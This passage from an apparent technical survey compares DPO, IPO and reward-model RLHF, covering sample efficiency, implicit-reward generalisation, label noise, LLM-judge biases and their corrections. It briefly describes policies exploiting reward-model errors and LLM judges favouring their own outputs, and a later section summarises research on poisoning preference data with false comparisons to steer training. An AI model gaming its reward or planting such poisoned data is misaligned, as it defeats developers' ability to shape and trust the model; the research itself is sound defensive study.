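The weights $w_s$ are sparse, with only $k$ of the $d$ non-zero, while $w_d$ may use all $d$ features. The reference policy chooses $b$ independently of $a$, so the value of the first token is $\beta\, w_d \cdot \psi(a)$ plus a constant. For the first token, the reward model has to learn only $w_s$, but the policy has to learn $w_s + w_d$. Both methods receive the correct weights for the second token.

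The error is the average squared difference between the true and estimated reward gaps on the $n$ training pairs. It is at most of order $k \log d / n$ for a reward model limited to $k$ non-zero weights out of $d$, and at least of order $d/n$ for DPO. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 50$, $k \log d$ is 345, so the reward model's error is about a third of DPO's if we ignore the unknown constants. This sparsity is realistic. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Yao, He and Gastpar that an effective reward model on frozen features can use only 4.2% to 7.5% of its weights.

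The theorem is less useful in practice than this suggests. Finding the best 50 of 1,000 features by exhaustive search would mean checking about $10^{85}$ combinations. A developer would instead penalise the sum of the absolute weights, which is computationally feasible, but the proven bound for this estimator is only of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$.

| Comparisons | Reward model, best subset | Reward model, feasible estimator | $d/n$ |
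|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00035 | 0.019 | 0.0010 |

The feasible estimator's bound is below $d/n$ only with fewer than about 2,900 comparisons. But the proof that DPO can't do better than $d/n$ requires $n$ to be of order $d^2$, or about a million. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any feasible way of fitting the reward beats DPO. The feasible estimator may do better than its bound, but showing this would require a separate proof.

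The bounds on the final policies' net reward are weaker still. Ignoring constants again, they favour the best-subset reward model only between about 1 million and 2.9 million comparisons, and they never favour the feasible one.

The task also helps the reward model because the features of the pair already contain the complicated part, $w_d \cdot \psi(a)$, so the reward model doesn't have to learn it. A DPO learner could also search for sparse weights if it calculated the reference policy's value function and subtracted this part. Ordinary DPO doesn't do this, and the calculation would take a lot of compute for long responses.

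Shi and colleagues note that the gap disappears if the reward and the policy's log-ratio are both linear in the same features of the whole response, because the two methods then have the same weights to learn. They also say their theorems don't directly extend to three or more tokens, though they expect the intuition to hold.

Shi and colleagues tested the claim that rewards need less data on GPT-2 Large, using between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. One set of labels recorded which response was better overall, and the other recorded which was safer. They trained one copy of the model with DPO and another as a reward model, with a linear output layer that produced a score. Every model reached at least 85% accuracy on its training data. With fewer comparisons, the reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label. This supports the claim, but the researchers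 describe no sparsity penalty in this experiment, so it doesn't show that sparsity is the reason. They also used the same training settings for both methods without tuning them extensively.

Earlier theoretical results were more mixed. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, studied rewards that are linear in $d$ features and judged policies by their reward without the KL penalty. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, when the true reward is linear, the statistical error is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ for RLHF and $d/(\beta n)$ for DPO. DPO's error falls faster as the dataset grows, but a small $\beta$ makes it larger. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's expression is smaller only above 100,000 comparisons. Both methods also have a bias because they train with the KL penalty but are judged without it.

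### Checking an answer and producing one

It is puzzling that a reward model should help at all, because it can't contain more information about people's preferences than the labels used to train it, and using it to score new responses adds none. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make this puzzle precise in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They prove that the tie described earlier, between methods whose rewards can express exactly the same functions, holds for any dataset, however small or unbalanced, given perfect optimisation and no reference policy. With a reference policy, the result also requires the unrestricted optimum to lie within the policy class.

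To find out why practice differs, they trained Pythia models to summarise text. They used the DPO loss to train the policy in every experiment, so that a difference between optimisers couldn't explain the results. They trained the reward models on the same comparisons as the policies, starting from the same checkpoint. They report evidence against three explanations: that online training merely keeps the policy closer to the reference, that sampling from the current policy makes optimisation easier, and that reward models can learn from a wider range of data. They acknowledge that these factors may still play a part.

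They favour the explanation that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. For example, you can check whether a route through a network is a Hamiltonian cycle, which visits every point once and returns to the start, by following it, but finding such a route in a large network can be extremely hard. If training finds a simple reward from the comparisons, reinforcement learning needs to search only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches the whole policy class. The equivalence theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes an exact search over all the rewards the network can express.

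In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge the related claim that an implicit reward is less accurate because its model must also learn to generate the correct answers. DPO's reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed, so a correct answer can score well and still be very unlikely. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. For example, if $\beta = 1$, $\delta = 2$ and the reference policy produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained policy may still produce one only about seven times in a billion.

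One experiment tested this on Hamiltonian cycles with Pythia-1B. Each preferred response was a valid cycle, and each rejected response was an invalid ordering of the same points. On new networks, the DPO-style model's implicit reward scored the valid cycle higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. But the DPO-style model didn't generate a single valid cycle, even for the training networks.

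This is strong evidence that learning to check doesn't require learning to generate. It is weaker evidence against Swamy and colleagues, whose explanation concerns the policy a developer ends up with. In the cycle experiment, the policy was useless for finding cycles even though its implicit reward was excellent. Razin and colleagues didn't test whether reinforcement learning with the separate reward model would have produced a better policy.

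### Why implicit rewards misjudge rephrased answers

Implicit rewards often rank new responses less accurately than explicit ones, and if generation isn't the cause, something else must be. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reported that DPO's implicit reward consistently did worse than an explicitly trained reward model in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trace the gap to how each reward uses the tokens in a response.

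A reward model calculates its score from the network's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the prompt and the whole response. Write $h(y)$ for this list. If only the final scoring layer is trainable, one training step on a pair changes the score of another response $\bar y$ by an amount proportional to

$$h(\bar y) \cdot \big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big)$$

So a response gains if its hidden state resembles the winner's more than the loser's. Because hidden states tend to capture meaning, a paraphrase of the winner usually gains too, even if the two share no words.

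An implicit reward is a sum of log-ratios for particular tokens, and raising one token's probability must lower the probability of others. Suppose a prompt has four one-token answers, "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Nope", which the reference policy produces with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A labeller prefers "Yes" to "No". For simplicity, suppose also that the hidden state is a single number that measures agreement. The table shows the effect of one training step that updates only the output layer, up to a scale factor for each method.

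| Answer | Hidden state | Change in reward model's score | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1.0 | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| Sure | 0.9 | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| No | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| Nope | −0.9 | −1.8 | −0.2 |

The reward model learns to prefer "Sure" to "Nope". Training lowers the implicit reward of both tokens by the same amount, because neither appeared in the training pair. Razin and colleagues prove that, in this simplified setting, the implicit reward ranks unseen tokens no better than chance, however long training lasts. A reward model can rank them correctly if the hidden states separate good answers from bad ones.

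With longer responses, the implicit reward can even reverse the preference. Razin and colleagues trained four small models, this time updating all the parameters, on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree, marked as preferred, and four that disagree. Both kinds of reward ranked these responses perfectly on new prompts. When they paraphrased the responses, the reward models remained perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only 1.9% of the time. Training had therefore raised the policies' probability of the paraphrased disagreements relative to that of the paraphrased agreements.

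The gap is smaller on realistic data. The researchers trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and tested them on new examples from it. They also had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French and Spanish. Reward models were generally more accurate than implicit rewards on both the original and the reworded responses. But when the same models were tested on mathematics and code, implicit rewards did as well or better. So implicit rewards have more trouble with changes in wording than with changes in subject.

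Razin and colleagues also tested a third kind of reward, where a language model is asked whether a response is good and the probability that it answers "Yes" is the score. Like an ordinary reward model, this generalised better to reworded responses than scoring a response by its own probability. This suggests that using the response's own probability as the score causes the problem, and that a separate scoring layer isn't the only way to fix it.

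These tests measure how well a reward ranks given responses. Ranking accuracy matters a great deal if a developer uses the reward to judge new responses, but less for a policy that only has to produce one good answer. For example, if the policy reliably outputs "Yes", a lower probability for "Sure" does little harm.

### Responses that nobody compared

Neither IPO nor DPO determines the probability of responses outside the dataset. Suppose the reference policy gives three responses equal probability, $\beta = 1$, and the dataset compares only $y_1$ and $y_2$, with 80% of people preferring $y_1$. DPO's loss is lowest whenever $y_1$ is four times as likely as $y_2$. Probabilities of 0.08, 0.02 and 0.9 satisfy this, so the policy can produce $y_3$ 90% of the time and still minimise the loss.

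A reward model scores $y_3$ even though nobody has judged that response. If $y_3$ gets the same score as $y_2$, the second stage of RLHF has a single optimum, which gives $y_1$ a probability of 0.67 and the other two 0.17 each. The KL penalty applies to samples from the current policy, so it discourages a large shift towards $y_3$. But if the reward model mistakenly scores $y_3$ five points above $y_2$, the optimum gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.97. Liu, Shi and Sun warn that a policy can exploit weaknesses in its reward model in this way.

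Researchers often measure coverage, or how well the data represent a policy, by the largest value of $\pi(y|x)/\mu(y|x)$. If a policy gives a response a probability of 0.5 and $\mu$ produces it once in a million times, the ratio is 500,000. According to *Beyond RLHF*, Song and colleagues showed in 2024 that DPO relies on a strong coverage assumption. When that assumption fails, DPO can raise the probability of responses that are outside the data and that the reference policy would never produce.

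The ratio can be too pessimistic, because a model may score a new response correctly by generalising from similar ones in its training data. *Beyond RLHF* therefore measures how much larger the average squared error in the reward can be on responses from the ideal policy than on responses from $\mu$. This measure can stay finite even if $\mu$ never produces some of the ideal policy's responses.

The paper uses this measure to give a theoretical reason why training on the policy's own samples tends to beat DPO-style likelihood methods. The errors of both kinds of method shrink in proportion to $1/n$, but the method that resembles RLHF has the better guarantee. That method adds an entropy term to the usual objective, and its target is an assumed ideal language model. The comparison is also between upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that RLHF always does better.

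Collecting new comparisons can correct errors that neither method can detect from the old ones. If the policy starts to produce $y_3$ often, the people comparing its responses will soon see it and can reject it. This works for online DPO as well as for RLHF. If the original reward model labels the new responses instead, its mistaken score for $y_3$ produces mistaken labels, and the developer learns nothing new about people's preferences.

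### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Over-optimisation means that a policy keeps improving on its training objective while its responses stop improving or get worse. It is a familiar risk with reward models, but it can also happen without one. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, argue that both RLHF and DPO treat an estimated reward as if it were exact, so they favour a response with a slightly higher estimated reward even when that estimate is much less certain. They add that stopping DPO when the validation loss stops improving isn't a reliable fix, because that loss is only loosely related to response quality.

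One theoretical aim is a guarantee that depends on how well the data cover a single good policy. DPO's guarantee depends on how well the data cover every policy it might choose, so a few poorly covered responses can undermine it. Two methods from 2024 already need only the weaker kind of coverage, but one assumes that the reference policy generated the data, and the other needs a known policy close to the one that did. The UltraFeedback dataset doesn't fit these assumptions well, since some of its responses came from proprietary models such as GPT-4, whose probabilities developers can't obtain.

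Barla and colleagues instead split the comparisons into separate subsets and train a small adapter on each with a more cautious version of the DPO loss. After correcting for differences in scale, they give each response the lowest probability that any of the resulting policies assigns it, then normalise. Suppose one policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Without the correction, the minimums are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which normalise to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The combined policy favours the second response because it is the only one to which both policies give a substantial probability.

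Nobody can calculate these minimums for every possible text, so the exact method draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability that depends on the others. In the example, it accepts half of the draws, so it needs two attempts on average. It needs more when the policies disagree more. An approximation that normalises token by token takes less compute.

The guarantee applies only when there are finitely many prompts and responses and a separate parameter for each, so it does not address the generalisation problems described above. In experiments, Barla and colleagues report consistent improvements over DPO on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and good results on the 34-billion-parameter Yi model. Developers can therefore reduce over-optimisation without fitting a reward model, but they have to train several policies and use more computation for each response.

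### Contests between PPO and DPO

The two 2024 comparisons mentioned earlier, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues) and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues), both used larger models and found cases in which PPO won. Xu and colleagues tested Llama models on safety and programming. According to Shi and colleagues, Xu's team concluded that a well-configured PPO consistently beat DPO. That configuration used large batches, normalised estimates of how much better each response was than expected, and gradual updates to the reference policy. Xu and colleagues also found that DPO could favour responses outside its training data, and suggested that running DPO in repeated rounds might work better.

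In 2025, Swamy and colleagues cited academic, industrial and open-source comparisons in which online two-stage methods beat purely offline ones. These comparisons favour RLHF as a whole, but they don't isolate the benefit of fitting a reward. RLHF differs from offline DPO in using a separate reward model and in training on newly generated responses, and either difference could explain its advantage. A fairer test would compare RLHF with online DPO, giving both the same number of human labels and the same amount of computing power.

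Developers' choices don't settle whether alignment requires fitting a reward. Swamy and colleagues observed in 2025 that the developers of the most capable models almost always used a reward model and online reinforcement learning. They also pointed to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which were trained by reinforcement learning on their own responses. But a program can check many mathematical and programming answers directly, so the success of these models doesn't show that developers need to fit a reward to comparisons.

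Some open recipes still use DPO and others use reinforcement learning, as the examples from Lambert's textbook at the start showed. One reason to accept DPO's weaknesses is that it takes less compute.

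## What a biased labeller does to each method

The results so far assume that labels reflect what people prefer. A label from an LLM judge reflects the judge's own preferences. We write $\tilde g(x,y,y')$ for the probability that the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$. More comparisons give a better estimate of $\tilde g$, but they don't bring $\tilde g$ any closer to $g$.

### Three kinds of label error

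In random label noise, every label has the same chance $e$ of coming out reversed, whatever the responses contain. A labeller who occasionally clicks the wrong button produces noise like this. The observed preference is then

$$\tilde g(x,y,y') = (1-e)\,g(x,y,y') + e\,\big(1 - g(x,y,y')\big)$$

The flip rate $e$ can also depend on the content of the pair, since labellers probably make more mistakes when comparing two long technical answers than two short ones. Systematic bias instead shifts the labels away from human preference in a consistent direction, for example towards longer responses.

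Label flips are equally likely whichever response a person prefers, which limits how far they can shift the labels. If 57% of people prefer a response, flips can produce any observed preference from 43% to 57%. If people are evenly split, the labels stay evenly split, so no flip rate can describe a judge that picks the longer response 90% of the time on such pairs.

### Biases in LLM judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on pairs of responses with essentially the same content. In some pairs, one response used Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and the other was plain prose. In others, one response was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The judge could declare a tie, and an unbiased judge always would. The table shows how often each judge chose the formatted or longer response, minus how often it chose the other one.

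| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

People may also like Markdown, so Soumik had two annotators judge 30 of the formatting pairs. The annotators preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average, GPT-4o 53%, and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. The samples are small and newer judges may behave differently, but a gap of up to 40 percentage points between judges and annotators is hard to dismiss.

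Position bias, a preference for the response in a particular slot, was at most 0.04 in the same study. Soumik measured it on identical responses, where a tie is the obvious answer, so it could be larger when the responses differ. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that handle images as well as text varied widely in how consistent their choices were when the order changed. They were even more vulnerable to padding than to position.

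*MM-JudgeBias* also found that judges tended to give their own outputs higher scores. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) puts the typical size of this self-preference at 10–25%, a range that summarises earlier work. One explanation, which *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) draws from earlier research, is that judges favour any text they find predictable, which includes their own.

Position bias is the easiest of these to deal with, because the developer controls the order. Suppose a judge's log-odds shift by 1 towards whichever response comes first, and the developer randomises the order. A preference of 0.9 then becomes 0.86 on average, and one of 0.6 becomes 0.58. Randomly flipping 4% of the labels in the first case and 10% in the second would have the same effect, so randomising the order turns position bias into content-dependent flips that are more common on close pairs. It doesn't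 reduce length bias, because the order doesn't affect which response is longer.

### What random flips do

Subtracting one half from each side of the flip formula gives

$$\tilde g - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\big(g - \tfrac12\big)$$

Random flips therefore pull every preference towards an even split by the same proportion. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that studies have found noise levels of 20% to 40% in preference data from both human and LLM labellers. At a flip rate of $e = 0.4$, preferences keep only a fifth of their distance from an even split.

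The average win rates $w$ that IPO uses shrink towards one half in the same proportion, so its optimum becomes

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\left(\frac{(1-2e)\,w(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Clean labels would give exactly this policy with a KL penalty of $\beta/(1-2e)$, which is five times $\beta$ at $e = 0.4$. A developer who knows $e$ can undo the effect by multiplying $\beta$ by $1-2e$, and one who doesn't may still find a suitable $\beta$ by trial and error. The same holds when the policy network is too limited to express the optimum, because the flips rescale the target for every pair by the same factor.

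DPO and Bradley–Terry reward models fit log-odds, which don't shrink evenly. At $e = 0.4$:

| True preference | Observed preference | True log-odds | Observed log-odds | Shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 2.20 | 0.32 | 6.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 5.1 |

Suppose there are two prompts, each with two responses and a uniform reference policy. With clean labels and $\beta = 1$, DPO gives the preferred responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. With noisy labels, lowering $\beta$ to 0.147 restores the 0.9, but the other probability overshoots to 0.63. A $\beta$ of 0.197 restores the 0.6 but leaves the first probability at 0.84. No single value restores both, although the distortion is modest once $\beta$ is about right.

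Random flips can also make the Bradley–Terry model false when it was true of the clean preferences. If 75% of people prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the model implies that 90% prefer A to C. A flip rate of 0.2 changes these figures to 65%, 65% and 74%, but the model now implies 78% for the last pair. The ranking stays the same if the dataset compares every pair equally often, because the fit then ranks responses by average win rate.

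Kallus's method, which learns the link function from the labels, should handle random label flips even if the flip rate $e$ is unknown. With flips, the preference probability is $e + (1-2e)\,\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$, which still increases with the score gap.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, changed DPO's loss so that random flips cancel out on average. Write $\ell(y_w, y_l)$ for the ordinary DPO loss when the label favours $y_w$. The corrected loss is

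$$\hat\ell(y_w,y_l) = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(y_w,y_l) - e\,\ell(y_l,y_w)}{1-2e}$$

To see why this works, suppose the true label favours $y_1$ over $y_2$. With probability $1-e$ we observe this label, and the numerator is $(1-e)\,\ell(y_1,y_2) - e\,\ell(y_2,y_1)$. With probability $e$ we observe the reverse, and the numerator is $(1-e)\,\ell(y_2,y_1) - e\,\ell(y_1,y_2)$. In expectation, the $\ell(y_2,y_1)$ terms cancel, leaving $\big((1-e)^2 - e^2\big)\,\ell(y_1,y_2) = (1-2e)\,\ell(y_1,y_2)$. Dividing by $1-2e$ recovers the clean loss.

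An earlier heuristic, conservative DPO, adds the two losses with weights $1-e$ and $e$ instead of subtracting one from the other. This makes the policy less confident but doesn't correct for the flipped labels. With unlimited data and $e = 0.4$, a true preference of 0.9 appears as 0.58 in the labels, and conservative DPO fits 0.516.

The correction has a cost. Chowdhury and colleagues prove, for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in $d$ features, that the error with $n$ comparisons is at most of order

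$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

At $e = 0.4$ this is five times the bound for clean labels, so matching the clean-label bound takes 25 times as many comparisons. In their experiments on film reviews and Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the corrected loss withstood noise better than DPO and conservative DPO. The theory assumes the developer knows $e$, but in practice they would tune it by cross-validation. The same correction works for training a reward model, so it gives no reason to prefer either approach.

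The correction may also worsen overfitting in a flexible network. For one observed label and an implicit reward gap of $u$, the corrected loss equals DPO's loss minus $\frac{e}{1-2e}\,u$. As $u$ grows, DPO's loss levels off at zero, but the corrected loss falls without limit. If the network can fit each label separately, the corrected loss therefore pushes it harder than DPO's loss does to overfit, including to the flipped labels.

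Liang and colleagues instead try to find the wrong labels and drop them. They prove that DPO's loss makes this difficult. Suppose 30% of labels are flipped, and take two pairs, one labelled correctly and one flipped, where 60% of people agree with the true label on each. The model's predicted preferences must be within 4 percentage points of their final values to guarantee that the flipped label has the higher loss, and a half-trained model is unlikely to be that close. Their method, ROPO, gives less weight to labels that strongly contradict the model's implicit reward, and repeatedly filters out the examples with the highest losses. With 40% artificial noise, its win rate fell by no more than 4%.

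### When flips depend on the content

A flip rate that varies between pairs can change the ranking without reversing any majority. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 86% prefer A to C, which fits the Bradley–Terry model. If labels are flipped only in comparisons between A and C, at a rate of 0.4, the observed preference for A over C falls to 57%. With a uniform behaviour policy, A's average win rate drops from 0.65 to 0.56, just below B's 0.57. IPO and a balanced Bradley–Terry fit then both rank B first.

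Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tested such noise on Pythia-1B, using a logistic model of each pair's features to decide which labels to flip. Their method, FA-DPO, learns a flip rate for each pair alongside the policy. For each model, the table shows how often its implicit reward correctly ranked clean test pairs from UltraFeedback, and how often another language model preferred its responses to the starting model's.

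| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 51.9% | 67.0% | 64.4% |
| Conservative DPO | 67.2% | 53.9% | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| Chowdhury and colleagues' loss | 70.1% | 47.7% | 65.6% | 57.8% |
| ROPO | 70.8% | 54.1% | 66.8% | 67.3% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 70.8% | 66.9% | 69.8% |

The correction for a constant flip rate did worst at 40%, with accuracy below chance. The other older methods ranked responses little better than chance, but the quality of the responses they generated barely fell. Quality fell much more on the other dataset, HH Golden, where DPO's win rate dropped from 87.0% to 26.9% and FA-DPO's from 88.7% to 78.6%.

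FA-DPO had an advantage because the flips came from the same kind of logistic model that it fits. But data can't distinguish a pair with true preference $p$ and flip rate $e$ from one with true preference $1-p$ and flip rate $1-e$, because both produce the same label probabilities. Xu and colleagues prove that their loss recovers the clean optimum when the flip rates are correct, but not that those rates can always be estimated from the labels alone.

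The method isn't designed to handle a consistent preference for longer responses either. Its features include the size of the length difference but not which response is longer, so it can learn that labels are unreliable when lengths differ, but not that they favour the longer response.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) tested IPO and DPO on labels from a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. In a small human evaluation, the IPO model beat both a model trained on the 50,000 original labels and one trained on random labels. The DPO model beat only the one trained on random labels. This fits the idea that DPO is more sensitive to label noise than IPO, but the sample was too small to settle the question.

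### Why no method detects systematic bias

Suppose a prompt has a short response and a long one. People prefer the short response with probability 0.7, but the judge prefers it with probability only 0.4. With uniform reference and behaviour policies and unlimited data, the methods give the short response these probabilities:

| Method | Human labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta = 1$ | 0.70 | 0.40 |
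| IPO, $\beta = 1$ | 0.55 | 0.475 |
| IPO, $\beta = 0.236$ | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Two-stage RLHF gives the same answers as DPO. At equal $\beta$, IPO moves much less because its objective is bounded. Replacing human labels with the judge's labels changes the gap in average win rates from 0.2 to −0.1, but the gap in log-odds from 0.85 to −0.41. Lowering IPO's $\beta$ until IPO matches DPO on human labels removes this advantage, and the bias then does the same damage to both (last row).

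The bound does help when the judge is nearly certain, as it does with unanimous labels. On Soumik's formatting pairs, people preferred Markdown 57% of the time and the most biased judge preferred it 97% of the time. If we match the two methods on the human figure in the same way, the judge's labels raise the probability of the Markdown response to 0.97 under DPO and 0.87 under IPO, still far above 0.57.

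None of these methods can detect the bias. A second population that really does prefer the short response only 40% of the time, with a judge that reports this accurately, would produce labels with exactly the same distribution. A method that uses only these labels therefore can't distinguish the two cases. Collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the bias.

Checking the reward model's fit won't reveal the bias either. If the judge's log-odds equal the human reward gap plus a bonus for each extra word, its labels follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the human reward plus the length bonus as the score. A reward model can learn this score and predict the judge's new labels as well as any model could.

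The corrections for flips increase the error. With an assumed flip rate of 0.2, Chowdhury and colleagues' loss turns the judge's 0.4 into $(0.4-0.2)/0.6 = 0.33$, which is further from the human 0.7. Recovering 0.7 would require a flip rate of 0.75, and applying that rate to every pair would reverse the preferences the judge gets right. Filtering has a similar problem. Once the model has learned to favour the long response, the 40% of labels that favour the short one look like mistakes, so a filter tends to remove the labels that agree with most people.

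### Reward distillation on skewed data

Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, argue that an explicit reward model gives some protection from flawed data, even without reinforcement learning. They first train a reward model on the comparisons, then train the policy to match the reward gap for each pair:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta\, h_\pi(y_1,y_2)\Big)^2\right]$$

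where $h_\pi$ is the difference between the two log-ratios, as in IPO. Unlike IPO's constant target, this one depends on how much better the reward model thinks the winner is.

To test this, they trained an oracle reward model on human comparisons of summaries and relabelled every pair with it, so they knew the true reward. The longer summary won 61% of the time in the full relabelled data. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which it won between 20% and 80% of the time. They tuned $\beta$ separately for each method and scored the final policies with the oracle.

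When the longer summary won half the time or less, every distillation method did significantly better than both DPO and IPO. The best method generally used five reward models, trained on subsets with different length skews, and a cautious objective that guards against relying on the wrong model. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best. A cautious version of DPO without a reward model did not do better than the distillation methods, which suggests that the reward model mattered.

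However, the oracle labelled every pair in this experiment correctly, and the skew came from which pairs the researchers selected. The experiment therefore tests whether a method learns a misleading association between length and quality, not whether it can recover from a judge that mislabels pairs. In the 0.7/0.4 example, a reward model that fits the judge's labels has a gap of −0.41, and distilling it gives the short response 0.40, the same as DPO does.

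The five-model version also required knowing that length was the problem. Fisch and colleagues found that on data skewed towards short summaries, the policy often matched reward models trained on the opposite skew. When they instead built the ensemble from checkpoints of one reward model's training, they saw no improvement. On a helpfulness dataset with no added bias, the five-model version beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO, so distillation adds little when the data are sound.

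### How little biased data it takes

A reward model can also learn a bias from very few labels. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took pairs from UltraFeedback and removed those containing bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs whose responses differed only in format, always marking the formatted one as preferred. After training, they measured how often the reward model preferred the formatted response in new pairs where both responses had the same content.

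| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The researchers tested bold text and lists in separate experiments. A share of 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. The added pairs are probably so effective because only format can explain their labels, and the researchers had removed the examples that might have contradicted them.

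Zhang and colleagues then labelled new responses with the biased reward models and trained Llama 3 8B on them with DPO. The trained policy picked up the bias and used more bold text and lists. They warn that online training can amplify such biases, because a policy can add formatting more easily than improve its content.

### Data that someone has corrupted on purpose

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) study how many false comparisons an attacker must add to make training produce a target policy. They prove that the number needed for DPO, relative to RLHF, grows with the distance between the target policy and the reference policy. In this setting, DPO is therefore harder to manipulate than RLHF when the target is far from the reference.

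The result depends on a penalty that ordinary DPO lacks. Nika and colleagues add $\frac{\lambda}{2}$ times the squared distance between the policy's parameters and those of the reference policy, and their minimum number of poisoned comparisons is roughly

$$\frac{\lambda}{0.28}\,\|\theta^\dagger - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2 - \bar n$$

where $\theta^\dagger$ and $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the parameters of the attacker's policy and the reference policy, and $\bar n$ is the number of clean comparisons. With $\lambda = 1$ and a distance of 10, the attacker needs about 360 comparisons if there are no clean ones. But if there are more than 360 clean comparisons, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing. The theory also assumes linear rewards and log-linear policies, so it says little about large networks trained on large datasets.

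### Does a separate reward model make bias easier to remove?

A separate reward model lets a developer look for bias and fix it before training the policy. Zhang and colleagues tested several public preference models on 200 pairs for each type of format. One Bradley–Terry reward model, FsfairX, preferred bold text in 95.5% of pairs.

But developers can run the same test on a DPO model. Zhang and colleagues tested the implicit reward of Zephyr, a model trained with DPO, and found that it scored bold text higher in 37.5% of pairs and exclamation marks higher in 72%. The developer learns of such a bias only after training the policy, so fixing it takes more work. With either kind of reward, the test finds only the biases that someone thought to look for.

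Removing a known bias from a reward model has also proved difficult. When other researchers fine-tuned FsfairX on data designed to reduce several biases, its preference for bold text fell to 77.5% but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%, according to Zhang and colleagues. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately before combining them, was neutral on lists at 50.5% but preferred bold text 98% of the time. Filtering out examples with the unwanted format discarded a lot of training data and weakened the model.

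Correcting for position bias has been more successful. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) models the judge's log-odds as the difference between two scores plus a constant bonus for the response shown first. Suppose a judge prefers $y_1$ 80% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0, so the score gap is their average, 0.69, and the debiased preference is 67%. Averaging the two percentages would give 65%, and Cai and colleagues show that such averages generally don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. They collected more than 410,000 judgements from 21 judges in both orders. They warn that a judge can still disagree with people after this correction.

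This method relies on scores, but it doesn't need a separate network to produce them. A developer could add the same constant to the implicit reward gap in DPO's loss. The correction is possible because the developer can change the order of the responses without changing the responses themselves.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to other biases. It models the judge's log-odds as the human reward gap plus a separate bias term. If length affects both parts, the judge's labels show only the total effect, so the method also uses a sample of trusted human labels. In tests with 17 judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, choosing comparisons that help to separate the two parts reduced the policy's average loss by 29.1%. The baseline also fitted a reward and a bias term, so the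 result shows the benefit of choosing comparisons well and doesn't test an explicit reward against DPO.

Du and colleagues also explain why checking a judge once may not be enough. Suppose the judge overrates long answers to coding questions and underrates long answers to medical ones by the same amount. The errors could cancel out in a balanced sample, but the judge would favour long answers overall if the developer then collected mostly coding comparisons.

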